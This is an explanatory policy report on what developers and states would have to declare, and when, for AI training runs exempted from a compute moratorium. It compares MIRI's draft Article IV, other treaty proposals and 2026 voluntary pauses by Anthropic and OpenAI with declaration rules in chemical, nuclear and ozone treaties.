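# Declaration and reporting duties for AI training runs exempted from a moratorium

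## What a training moratorium and an exemption from it are

A training moratorium is an agreed ban on training AI models above a stated size, lasting until the parties lift it. An exemption, which people who draft such agreements also call a "carveout", permits a specific training run, or a class of runs, that the moratorium would otherwise forbid. In return, the developer of an exempted run would have to tell the authorities what it is about to train and on which machines, what happens during training, and where the finished model goes.

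No such moratorium is in force. A handful of draft agreements cover one, but none has been tried. States have long declared dangerous things to each other under arms-control treaties, but those treaties don't cover AI training. There are also some AI laws with other purposes and a few technical experiments on checking what computers have done.

### How developers train a model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training means finding good values for the weights, which start out random. The developer's software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the actual next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers call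 this initial stage pre-training, and it usually takes most of the computing.

After pre-training, a model continues text well but follows instructions badly. Post-training addresses this with more targeted training, for example on written samples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, which is one form of post-training, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a person grades them, and the software adjusts the weights to favour the kinds of attempts that earned high grades. Running the trained model is called inference. Anyone writing a ban has to decide which of these activities it covers. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat restricting training, post-training and inference as separate capacities, since a rule about new training does little about a dangerous model that already exists.

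During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, mostly so that a hardware fault doesn't erase weeks of work. A checkpoint from late in the run is nearly the finished model. Anyone who has it and the matching code can run it or continue training it elsewhere.

Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP: the number of individual arithmetic steps the chips carry out. For a "dense" model, in which every weight takes part in processing every token, a rule of thumb gives the total:

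training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The six comes from roughly two operations per weight to make each prediction and four more to work out the correction.

Suppose a moratorium forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, also written 1e24, and a developer of medical AI wants to train a dense model with 50 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 50 billion × 10 trillion = 3e24 FLOP, three times the limit, so the developer needs an exemption. The developer has 2,048 H100s, an NVIDIA chip commonly used as a yardstick for AI computing capacity. One H100 can do at most 989 trillion half-precision operations a second, and real training runs achieve only part of that. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would do about 8.1e17 operations a second and finish the run in about 43 days.

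### Why the ban falls on compute

Supporters of a moratorium worry about what a model can do. The usual reason for limiting FLOP instead is that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers can forecast with some accuracy how well a larger model will predict text, but it is much harder to say which skills will come with the better prediction, and developers mostly find out by testing the trained model. FLOP can be calculated from the training plan. The medical developer can work out its 3e24 FLOP before training starts, and an inspector can repeat the calculation.

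The published plans also rely heavily on a more practical reason. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published a draft agreement between the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft argues that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, but that AI hardware passes through a few bottlenecks: NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC fabricates them, and only ASML makes the machines TSMC needs to do so. Barnett and colleagues at MIRI likewise call compute the main point of intervention.

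MIRI's draft would cap training at 1e24 FLOP, the figure borrowed in the example, and bring any cluster larger than 16 H100s under monitoring. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would need about five years to reach that cap. The cap is low by industry standards. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 1e25 FLOP by 2025, the first of them GPT-4. The medical run, at 3e24 FLOP, would be illegal even though it is much smaller than the training runs for any of those models.

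Compute is only a proxy for danger, though, so a fixed ceiling can be too loose or too strict. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same FLOP, so the ceiling allows increasingly capable models over time. To address this, MIRI proposes restricting some kinds of research and letting an international body revise the thresholds. The ceiling can also block less dangerous models, because a FLOP count doesn't reflect a model's purpose. Training a model on radiology reports and clinical notes can take the same three septillion operations as training a general-purpose agent.

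### The argument over exemptions

A ceiling low enough to stop the runs people fear will also stop some that few people fear, and an exemption is the obvious remedy. MIRI's draft would let the international body authorise specialised runs, for instance for "narrow safety or medical purposes". The argument for exempting safety research is that people need models to study if they are to learn how to control advanced ones, so a moratorium that blocks their work also delays the point at which anyone could sensibly lift it. In medicine, a ban would delay treatments. Self-driving vehicles are another candidate, because a driving model may need a great deal of compute to train but do nothing except drive. Barnett and colleagues include political viability and the preservation of AI's benefits among the things designers of a halt have to consider, and a moratorium that visibly deprived patients of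 medicines would have little support after a year or two.

The case for allowing no exemptions is that large training runs are hard to tell apart. A 50-billion-weight medical model and a general-purpose model of the same size use the same chips and largely the same code, and a developer could turn the medical run into the general one by changing the training data in the third week. Under a ban without exemptions, inspectors don't need to distinguish between them, because any large run is a violation. Barnett and colleagues see a similar advantage in one of their plans, a moratorium on producing new AI chips, which rival states could check easily because they would only have to confirm that factories are making no new cutting-edge chips. For existing chips, they describe a choice between shutting them off completely and permitting some verified workloads. MIRI is about as hostile to large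 training runs as any organisation in the field, but its draft still allows exemptions.

An exemption weakens a moratorium very little if outsiders can confirm that an exempted run is what its developer declared. Otherwise, developers could file declarations and still use the exemption to evade the moratorium, and a flat ban would be the better rule.

### Who owes what, to whom, and when

A declaration for an exempted run is a formal statement of facts, and the developer is legally answerable for its truth. It must be correct, meaning that what the developer states is true, and complete, meaning that the developer has left out nothing it had to include. If a developer accurately describes 2,048 chips but doesn't mention another thousand in a different building, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

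The medical developer has duties before, during and after the run. Before starting, it declares its compute budget (the total FLOP it will use), the facility, the model design and the training data. During the 43 days, it reports on progress and test results. It halts the run and tells the international body if there is a stop-and-report trigger, which is a result or event that the rules define in advance as a reason to do so. Afterwards, it files a final report and a custody declaration, which states where every copy of the weights is, who controls it, and what anyone has derived from it.

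If an inspector discovers on day 5 that the training data has little to do with medicine, someone can still stop the run. By day 50 the model exists, and its 50 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up about 100 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

Agreements of this kind bind states directly and companies only indirectly, so the developer declares to its own government under domestic law, and the government answers to an international body under the agreement. In MIRI's version, each state would have a domestic agency enforce and document compliance, while a Coalition Technical Body would receive reports on training runs and monitor them, under a council that initially consists of the United States and China. If the medical developer lies about its data, its government has vouched for a false declaration and must explain itself to the other states, even if its officials knew nothing.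 Making the government responsible for the developer is useful because governments have courts and police and an international body does not. The main weakness is that a government may prefer to protect a company it is proud of. In addition to this reporting, MIRI's draft would put American and Chinese inspectors on site, and both would have to approve a monitored run.

### Voluntary pauses in late 2026

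The training pauses that AI developers had made by December 2026 were voluntary and covered only their own models. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced on 30 November that it had postponed training its next model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), opposes a moratorium. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. He does want the industry to slow down, and had already argued for this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi points out that the worry about authoritarian states seems to apply to an American pause that China does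 not join, and asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. That is the right question because a moratorium is by definition an agreed ban, whereas a company's pause binds only that company.

Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, no safety incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale internal research continues. Anthropic is using the time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds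 that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects.

Anthropic will also try out a waiting period, which Lotz (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier", the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic may still use a model for security and safety research during the 14 days if it has cleared the model internally as safe to use.

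This is a small-scale exemption, and a declaration would have to settle which models it covers and which projects count as safety research. Anthropic now decides both for itself. Safety research is hard to separate from other training work even in good faith, because the company is reworking its reinforcement-learning tasks and pre-training data to improve alignment, and future models will learn from that material. The accounts by Mynavi News, The Straits Times and Lotz mention no duty to declare the exempt work to anyone, although Anthropic has begun to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who might come across it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the measures as experiments and makes no permanent commitment to them.

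Estimates differ on how much these pauses slow AI development. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) expects a smaller effect. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. His group's model estimates that the pre-training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. These medians come from a speculative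 model with very wide ranges, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight. The reason a delay can have so little effect is easier to accept. A company that postpones one large run but continues its other research has stopped only part of what improves its models, so the work that a pause leaves alone can matter more than the pause's length.

Amodei proposes something stricter for legislation. Diario TI lists a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, again with an exception for safety work, and risk assessments each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Those assessments come closest to a declaration before the run. thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone can specify a report that companies would find hard to game, and claims that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and another that it actually follows. Amodei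 would also have regulators block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than cap compute. Lifland disagrees and favours caps on the compute that companies use for AI research. Amodei's law would cover only frontier companies, so the medical developer with its 3e24 FLOP would probably have no duties under it.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits would loosen over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.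 Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

OpenAI has also decided to publish its perplexity results over time, despite their commercial sensitivity. This reporting is voluntary, nobody checks it, and there is no penalty for errors. In the same statement, the company complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether rival developers follow comparable standards.

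## What draft agreements ask of an approved training run

OpenAI and Anthropic now choose what to disclose about their own training. Under a moratorium, a developer would have to ask for an exemption, and whoever decided would want to know a good deal first. Draft agreements differ on what the developer should hand over and who should approve the run. They also use words like "report", "notice" and "declare" loosely, which makes them easy to misread.

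### Applying, notifying, declaring and reporting

When the medical developer applies for an exemption, it asks for permission and must wait for an answer. Notifying is less demanding, because the developer only tells the international body that training will start on 1 March, perhaps some weeks ahead so that inspectors can travel, and then starts. Declaring means vouching for facts, such as 2,048 H100s in a particular building and a model with 50 billion weights. Reporting means passing on what has happened since, such as the test results from day 20.

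One document can serve several of these purposes. The medical developer's application would consist largely of declarations, and officials could approve the run without checking any of them, so approval wouldn't show that they were true. Even a developer that has declared everything honestly can't begin while its application is pending.

The terms used in draft agreements don't reliably show what a state must do. The fullest draft is MIRI's, set out article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Article V, which also creates a register of chips, requires states to give 14 days' "advance notice" before anyone moves AI chips, but the international body must approve each transfer, so the notice is in effect an application. Article IV, on training, requires a state to "report" certain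 runs before they begin, which means declaring facts about a planned run and, in at least some versions, also applying for permission.

The difference between giving notice and applying for approval matters most when nobody replies, because a developer that only had to give notice can go ahead, while one that applied for approval has to keep waiting. MIRI's team has published versions of Article IV with opposite rules on this.

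### The thresholds in Article IV

Article IV sorts training runs by compute. Below 1e22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the international body. Between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP, a run can be legal, but the state must report it first. Above 1e24 FLOP, training is illegal without an exemption.

Scher and colleagues chose the lower figure partly to avoid affecting hobbyists. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to reach it, so nobody would cross it by accident. They set the upper figure below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3e24 FLOP to train. The medical run is the same size, so its exemption would permit enough compute to train a leading general-purpose model of 2025. The council would be relying on the developer to use different data for a different purpose.

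Post-training has a lower ceiling of 1e23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had passed 1e24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of their developers had released the weights, so no agreement could stop people from using these models, but it could still stop people from changing them substantially. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has another version of the draft. Article II of that version defines post-training to include any training of a model that predates the agreement.

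This may let the medical developer avoid asking for an exemption. It could take an existing open model with 50 billion weights and continue training it on medical text. At six operations per weight per token, the training would reach 1e23 FLOP after about 330 billion tokens. That is a thirtieth of the 10 trillion tokens the developer had planned to use, but still a lot of medical text. The developer's state would have to report the training if the developer planned to use more than about 33 billion tokens.

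The rules are less clear for a developer that completes its exempted run and then wants to spend another 2e23 FLOP on reinforcement learning. The paper's commentary describes the post-training limit as a rule for older models, but the website's definition also covers post-training of new models. The exemption clause mentions runs above 1e24 FLOP and runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP, but not the separate ban on post-training above 1e23 FLOP. A careful developer would request approval for both stages in one application.

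### What the international body gets to see

For a run in the reporting range, the state must provide all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP before training starts. It must also give the international body's staff supervised access to all the data, with a log of who has seen what and protections against copying. If the staff can't see enough of the data, the body may refuse the run for that reason alone. The body can also request any other documents about the run.

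The website version, *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, requires the report to include the code and the FLOP estimate, and treats access to the data separately. Scher and colleagues also include the training data in the report, but staff may review it at the training facility or through a secure system. They restrict access to protect trade secrets and personal information, including health records. The medical developer would need that protection more than most, since it may have promised hospitals that no outsider would read their clinical notes.

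Training rarely goes exactly to plan, so the international body would approve a set of small changes in advance. The medical developer might ask for permission to lower the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, if training became unstable. It could then make the change at once and report it afterwards. Without advance approval, it would have to leave 2,048 chips idle while it waited for an answer, or make the change and break the rules. Deciding which changes count as small is difficult. Replacing a damaged batch of radiology reports probably counts, but replacing the radiology reports with computer code does not, even if the new files are the same size.

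During the run, the body may monitor the training and request checkpoints, including the final model. If it finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order that run or a whole class of runs to pause until it considers them safe. Neither version defines "worrisome", and both leave the initial details of monitoring to an unwritten annex.

Most of these duties therefore apply before training starts. During the 43 days, Article IV clearly requires the medical developer's side to report only pre-approved changes unprompted. It must provide anything else only if the international body asks, so failing to hand over a checkpoint on day 20 would not breach the article if the inspector forgot to request it. After the run, the state must hand over the final model on request, but the article doesn't require a closing report on how much compute the developer used. An annex could add that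 requirement.

### Who has to approve the run

Under the website version, a run is approved if the international body doesn't respond within 30 days. The body can extend this deadline as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, but a state can appeal against excessive delays. Scher and colleagues instead require American and Chinese inspectors to be physically present at the training facility, and both must approve the run in writing before it starts. Either can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, which the website version doesn't have.

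The 30-day rule protects developers from a slow or understaffed agency, but it is a bad rule for a moratorium. An agency that receives 200 reports in a month and reads 50 of them has approved the other 150, including any false ones, unless it sends out extensions. Requiring signatures creates the opposite risk, because the medical run waits if the Chinese inspector is ill or Beijing is annoyed about something unrelated. Article IV sets no deadline for the inspectors and provides no appeal. Either government could also hold up the other's companies for commercial advantage. The threat of retaliation gives each a reason for restraint, but a developer from a third country has no inspector who could retaliate on its behalf. The stricter rule still seems better for runs near the ceiling, because a model leak can't be reversed, unlike a needless delay, which costs money.

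The two versions also differ in who sees the developer's confidential information. Under the website's version, the international body keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it decides that a run violates the treaty, in which case it gives all parties enough information to judge. Under the paper's version, it shares information about declared runs with the United States and China so that each can verify them independently. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification under their agreement risks leaking sensitive information. A European medical company might reasonably worry about two foreign governments learning how it trains its models.

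Under the website version, an exemption needs a two-thirds majority of the agreement's Executive Council. In the paper, the technical body may authorise exemptions itself, but any member of the council, at first the United States or China, can veto its decision. Both versions list safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as possible subjects, along with other activities that the body's director-general considers safe. An exemption can also create a presumption that the body will approve runs below the ceiling, between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP.

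These exemptions cover "activities", so the council could exempt medical training in general instead of this developer's run. A general exemption would save paperwork, but it would allow more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued, a developer using 3e24 FLOP two years after the exemption was granted could train a model that would have taken 2.7e25 FLOP when it was granted. MIRI's limits on research might slow this, but nobody knows by how much. An exemption for a single run, with an expiry date, avoids the problem.

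### The gap above 1e24 FLOP

The website version places the fewest duties on the runs that most need monitoring. Its reporting duty covers "any training run between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP", and the medical run, at 3e24, is above that range. The duties to provide code, data and checkpoints cover the same range, so none of them clearly applies to the medical run either. That leaves the exemption clause, which lets the council permit larger runs "with ISIA oversight" (ISIA is the website's name for the international body), but Article IV doesn't define oversight.

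Suppose the medical developer cut its training data from 10 trillion tokens to 3 trillion. The run would then use 9e23 FLOP, below the ceiling, and the state would have to submit the full report. At 10 trillion tokens, the run would need an exemption, but the reporting clause, read literally, would not require the state to report any of the listed items. The drafters can hardly have intended this. Most likely they wrote the reporting clause for ordinary legal runs and didn't revise it after adding exemptions.

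The council could make each exemption conditional on the missing duties. This would help somewhat, but the duties would then depend on negotiation. A developer with a popular product and a friendly government might get fewer duties, and the next applicant would cite that as a precedent.

MIRI's team has published Article IV of its paper in more than one wording. One version repeats the range of 1e22 to 1e24 FLOP and also applies it to the inspectors' approval and the approved techniques, so the medical run would be exempt from those too. The current wording requires a report on every run above 1e22 FLOP, so the medical run's code, data and FLOP estimate would have to be reported. Anyone who adapts the website text should remove the upper limit, which is a small edit.

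Even with that correction, an exempted run faces few requirements beyond those for a small one. The medical run is 300 times the size of the smallest run a state must report, and it is legal only because the council has made an exception. The additional requirement is again "oversight", which the article does not define. It would make sense to require more when the stakes are higher, starting with scheduled reports during training and an account afterwards of where the weights went.

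The developer would also have a strong reason to make sure its permission is valid. Under the definitions on the If Anyone Builds It website, a run that breaks the limits without the international body's explicit authorisation is presumed to be intended to create artificial superintelligence, which the agreement exists to prevent. That presumption would apply equally to a secret weapons project and a medical company whose exemption had lapsed.

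### Drafts without an exemption clause

An earlier proposal, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), sets the same ceiling of 1e24 FLOP but allows no exemptions, so the medical developer could not train a model above it. The treaty would also ban the possession and use of models above the ceiling, including existing ones, which MIRI's draft mostly leaves alone. Between 1e21 and 1e24 FLOP, states would regulate developers, who would have to show that they were following appropriate safeguards, such as risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits.

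Under Miotti's treaty, each state would report the amount and location of its large concentrations of advanced chips to "relevant international authorities", which the treaty doesn't name. Those authorities would learn that a certain building held 2,048 H100s, but they would receive no declaration of what the developer was training on them. The treaty also requires each state to have an emergency plan for halting dangerous development, for instance by stopping a run before or just after it crosses the ceiling. To do that, a government must know which runs are under way and how far they have got, but the treaty leaves each government to work out how to collect that information. The international agency that would check all this would be negotiated later.

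His definition of FLOP also leaves a gap, because it counts 32-bit operations and gives no rule for converting the 16-bit operations that the medical developer would use. A lawyer who read it literally could argue that most of the run didn't count. The definitions on MIRI's book website avoid this by using the half-precision equivalent or the total number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher.

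*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and recommends a "conditional" treaty, which would let developers train above a compute threshold if they accepted rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the models, the developer's information security and its internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A developer training a medical model wouldn't have to justify an exemption, but it would have to satisfy the auditors, as would a company training a general-purpose model of the same size.

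The weak point is the judgement that a risk is unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues report in their review that nobody yet knows how to build valid, reliable and comprehensive tests of AI models, and they cite the British institute's own view that its tests can't certify a system as safe. When tests are inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof, and the review describes a disagreement about this. The researcher Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests dramatic enough to persuade them and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a bioweapon. Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers produce "affirmative evidence of safety". A moratorium with exemptions largely follows Miotti and Wasil's approach, because a developer that can't make its case stays banned.

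The proposals in the review set thresholds ranging from 1e21 to 1e25 FLOP. At 1e25, the medical run would need no permission. Some proposals would confine the largest permitted runs to a single international laboratory. One of these, by Tolga Bilge, sets the boundary at 1e23 FLOP, so the medical developer would have to give its project to that laboratory or abandon it. The company would then have no opportunity to lie, but somebody outside the laboratory would still have to check what the laboratory was training.

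### Scientific preserves

A more recent proposal exempts places instead of training runs. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explain it in the opinion article *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are of little practical use for training new ones. States would gradually retire the older chips.

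The English version of the article, which Mint carried, has one sentence on the exemption. It says that adequate cooperation might make it possible to create "internationally governed scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for "declared, transparent research workloads".

Concentrating chips in a few preserves would give inspectors fewer places to watch. If nearly all the training-capable chips are inside the preserves, a large cluster anywhere else is suspicious whatever its owner says it is doing. Under Article IV, by contrast, inspectors may find a legal run in any declared data centre. But someone would still have to verify that a run declared as medical inside a preserve is medical, and the paper doesn't specify who would do this or what the declaration would contain. It also doesn't specify how many chips a preserve could hold or who could use them.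 A company training a product for sale may not count as doing "research".

Their confidence that cheating would be detected also depends on the size of the run. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, points out that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, which would be very hard to disguise as other work. The medical run needs 2,048 chips for 43 days, less than a hundredth as many chip-days. Checks designed to catch a run the size of Astra's could easily miss it, so a state that wanted a ceiling of 1e24 FLOP couldn't rely on Fithian's argument without much finer monitoring.

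A model trained in a preserve might also need a second permission before anyone could use it. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who also co-wrote the paper, told Nautilus that manufacturers could build inference-only chips that run only models that have passed safety standards and been approved. A hospital with such chips couldn't run the new medical model until somebody added it to the approved list, even if the developer had correctly declared every detail of its training.

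## What chemical, nuclear and ozone treaties require to be declared

A moratorium could draw on existing treaties for its declaration rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention, nuclear safeguards agreements and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer all restrict dangerous materials, permit some uses of them, and require states to account for those uses. States have filed these declarations for decades, and some of the declarations have been false.

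### Chemical agents for permitted purposes

Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals closest to being weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin and the shellfish poison saxitoxin. States may make them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes (testing gas masks, for example). This is very close to a moratorium with exemptions. Part VI of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the conditions. A state may never hold more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

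Most production must take place at a single small facility. No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, the larger vessels together may not exceed 500 litres, and the production lines may not be set up to run continuously. An inspector can check all of this before production starts. Some other facilities may produce up to 10 kilograms a year each. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for non-protective purposes don't have to declare anything.

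The 100-gram threshold applies to a facility's total for the year, so a laboratory can't avoid it by working in many small batches. A compute ceiling needs a similar rule. Otherwise a developer could train up to 9e23 FLOP, stop, and start a "new" run from the last checkpoint.

At least 180 days before a new facility opens, the state must give the facility's exact location, diagrams and a list of equipment to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the treaty. Changes also require 180 days' notice. The state then makes two declarations a year. At least 90 days before the year begins, it declares what it expects to produce and why. Within 90 days after the year ends, it declares what the facility made, used, stored and shipped, and which ingredients went into its products.

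The advance duties would suit an AI training run quite well. If the medical developer wanted to start on 1 March, its government would have to describe the facility by early the previous September. The yearly account would suit the run badly because the run would end in mid-April and the account would not be due until 31 March of the following year, when the model would be almost a year old.

Each state approves its own facilities, so the OPCW inspects projects but doesn't decide in advance whether to permit them. At facilities other than the single small-scale facility, inspectors check that nobody is making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, that nobody has diverted any, and that the declared quantities are accurate and "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". A laboratory that truthfully declares 8 kilograms for a project that needs 8 grams would still have to explain the excess.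 An AI inspector could likewise ask why a radiology model needs 10 trillion tokens.

When one state sends a Schedule 1 chemical to another, both must normally notify the OPCW at least 30 days ahead, and the recipient may not pass it on to a third state. Because both notices describe the same shipment, a false notice would conflict with the other unless both governments lied. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a similar system, in which developers would notify an authority before a large run and companies that rent out computing power would verify the notice before granting access. The rental company's check wouldn't apply to the medical developer, which owns its chips.

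### The nuclear balance sheet

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons sign agreements that let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to bombs. The IAEA's template for these agreements is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153.

A state first provides design information, as early as possible before nuclear material enters a new facility. This information covers the facility's purpose, capacity, location and layout, and how the operator will measure the material. Inspectors may visit to check it. The state can keep particularly sensitive drawings on its own premises and let inspectors read them there, much as Scher and colleagues propose for training data.

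The IAEA uses the design information to divide the facility into "material balance areas", where the operator can measure everything that comes in or goes out. When material arrives, leaves or changes form, the state files an inventory change report within 30 days of the end of that month. Periodically, the operator also measures everything that is physically there, and the state files a material balance report within 30 days. The arithmetic is simple:

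book inventory = opening physical inventory + increases − decreases

material unaccounted for = book inventory − closing physical inventory

Suppose a fuel plant starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 180. The books show 520 kilograms, but the operator can find only 519. Someone may have stolen the missing kilogram, or it may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be off, so the IAEA has to state the limits of accuracy along with the missing amount. A discrepancy of one kilogram means very little if the plant's measurements are good to within 3 kilograms, but the state needs an explanation if they are good to within 100 grams. A plant that reported a discrepancy of exactly zero every time would also be suspicious.

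To check the operator's figure of 519 kilograms, inspectors can compare the reports with the plant's records, which the operator must keep for at least five years, take their own measurements, and put seals on containers. They announce most routine visits a day or a week ahead, but may make some without warning.

A state must send a special report without delay if an unusual incident suggests that it has lost more material than an agreed limit. It must also send one if the containment has unexpectedly changed so that somebody could remove material without authorisation, even if nothing seems to be missing. A good rule for AI would copy the second condition. The medical developer would have to report that an intruder had reached the server holding its checkpoints, without first establishing whether the intruder had copied any.

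INFCIRC/153 also requires the IAEA to exempt limited quantities of nuclear material from safeguards if a state asks. These include up to one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium, and up to 20 tonnes of the most depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment.

### Yearly accounts for asthma inhalers

The Montreal Protocol phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. Some asthma inhalers used CFCs as a propellant, so the parties temporarily allowed "essential uses". *Decision VIII/9*, which the UNEP Ozone Secretariat publishes, sets the timetable for approving these uses. A government nominates a use by 31 January, an expert panel makes its recommendation by 30 April, and the parties decide later that year on production for a subsequent year. In an emergency, the Secretariat can authorise up to 20 tonnes after consulting the panel.

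By 31 January each year, a government that has received an exemption must report the quantities it produced and consumed, and what it used them for. For each exempted import, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's form has the state name the decision that approved the use, so anyone can compare the tonnes the parties allowed with the tonnes the state used. In a 2026 compliance report, the Secretariat noted that the only party with a 2025 "critical-use" exemption, a separate category for the pesticide methyl bromide, had submitted its account.

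An exemption from an AI moratorium could easily work this way. The parties would grant the medical developer 3e24 FLOP for one named purpose, and its government would later account for all of it. But Decision VIII/9 does not provide for inspectors, so the accuracy of the account depends on the government's figures.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

According to an IAEA guide for states, the agency bases its verification work on states' declarations. This makes it much easier to check whether a declaration is correct than whether it is complete. An inspector can check correctness by going to the listed room and weighing what is there, but checking completeness means looking for something undeclared, possibly in a building that isn't on the list. A search that finds nothing can't fully confirm that the declaration is complete, because the inspector may have looked in the wrong place.

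INFCIRC/153 covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, so the state must declare all of it. During routine inspections, however, inspectors have access only to agreed points and the operator's records. Many states have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which requires them to declare more and gives inspectors wider access. South Korea's protocol entered into force in February 2004, and that August the government declared that scientists at a state research institute had secretly enriched uranium.

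The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes nuclear activities that South Korea had not declared. Around 1980, scientists ran a small chemical enrichment experiment. In 1982, scientists in Seoul dissolved a small irradiated fuel assembly, containing about 0.7 grams of plutonium, to study how to separate plutonium from uranium. Two laboratories made about 154 kilograms of uranium metal in the 1980s. In 2000, scientists used lasers to produce 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of about 10% and a peak of 77%. Some of the earlier laser research used depleted uranium that the IAEA had exempted from safeguards.

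South Korea's declarations about the plutonium experiment were both incomplete and incorrect. It never reported the solution of uranium and plutonium. It also incorrectly reported on 31 May 1982 that the assembly was still in the reactor, although the scientists had already taken it apart, and in 1983 it incorrectly wrote the assembly off as unirradiated.

The experiments came to light slowly. In November 1997, the IAEA found two particles containing plutonium in samples from a shielded laboratory in Seoul. The sampling technique was fairly new, so the agency was cautious and didn't raise the matter until December 1999. South Korea acknowledged nothing at the time. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and the government admitted the experiment in March 2004. It had meanwhile refused two requests to visit the laser centre. It let inspectors in that month but didn't let them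 take samples. Its August declaration still left out some of the work on uranium metal, which the inspectors discovered themselves. They asked about the chemical experiment after reading open sources.

More than six years passed between the discovery of the two particles and the admission. At that pace, an inspector who noticed something odd about the medical run on day 10 would not get an answer until long after the model was obsolete.

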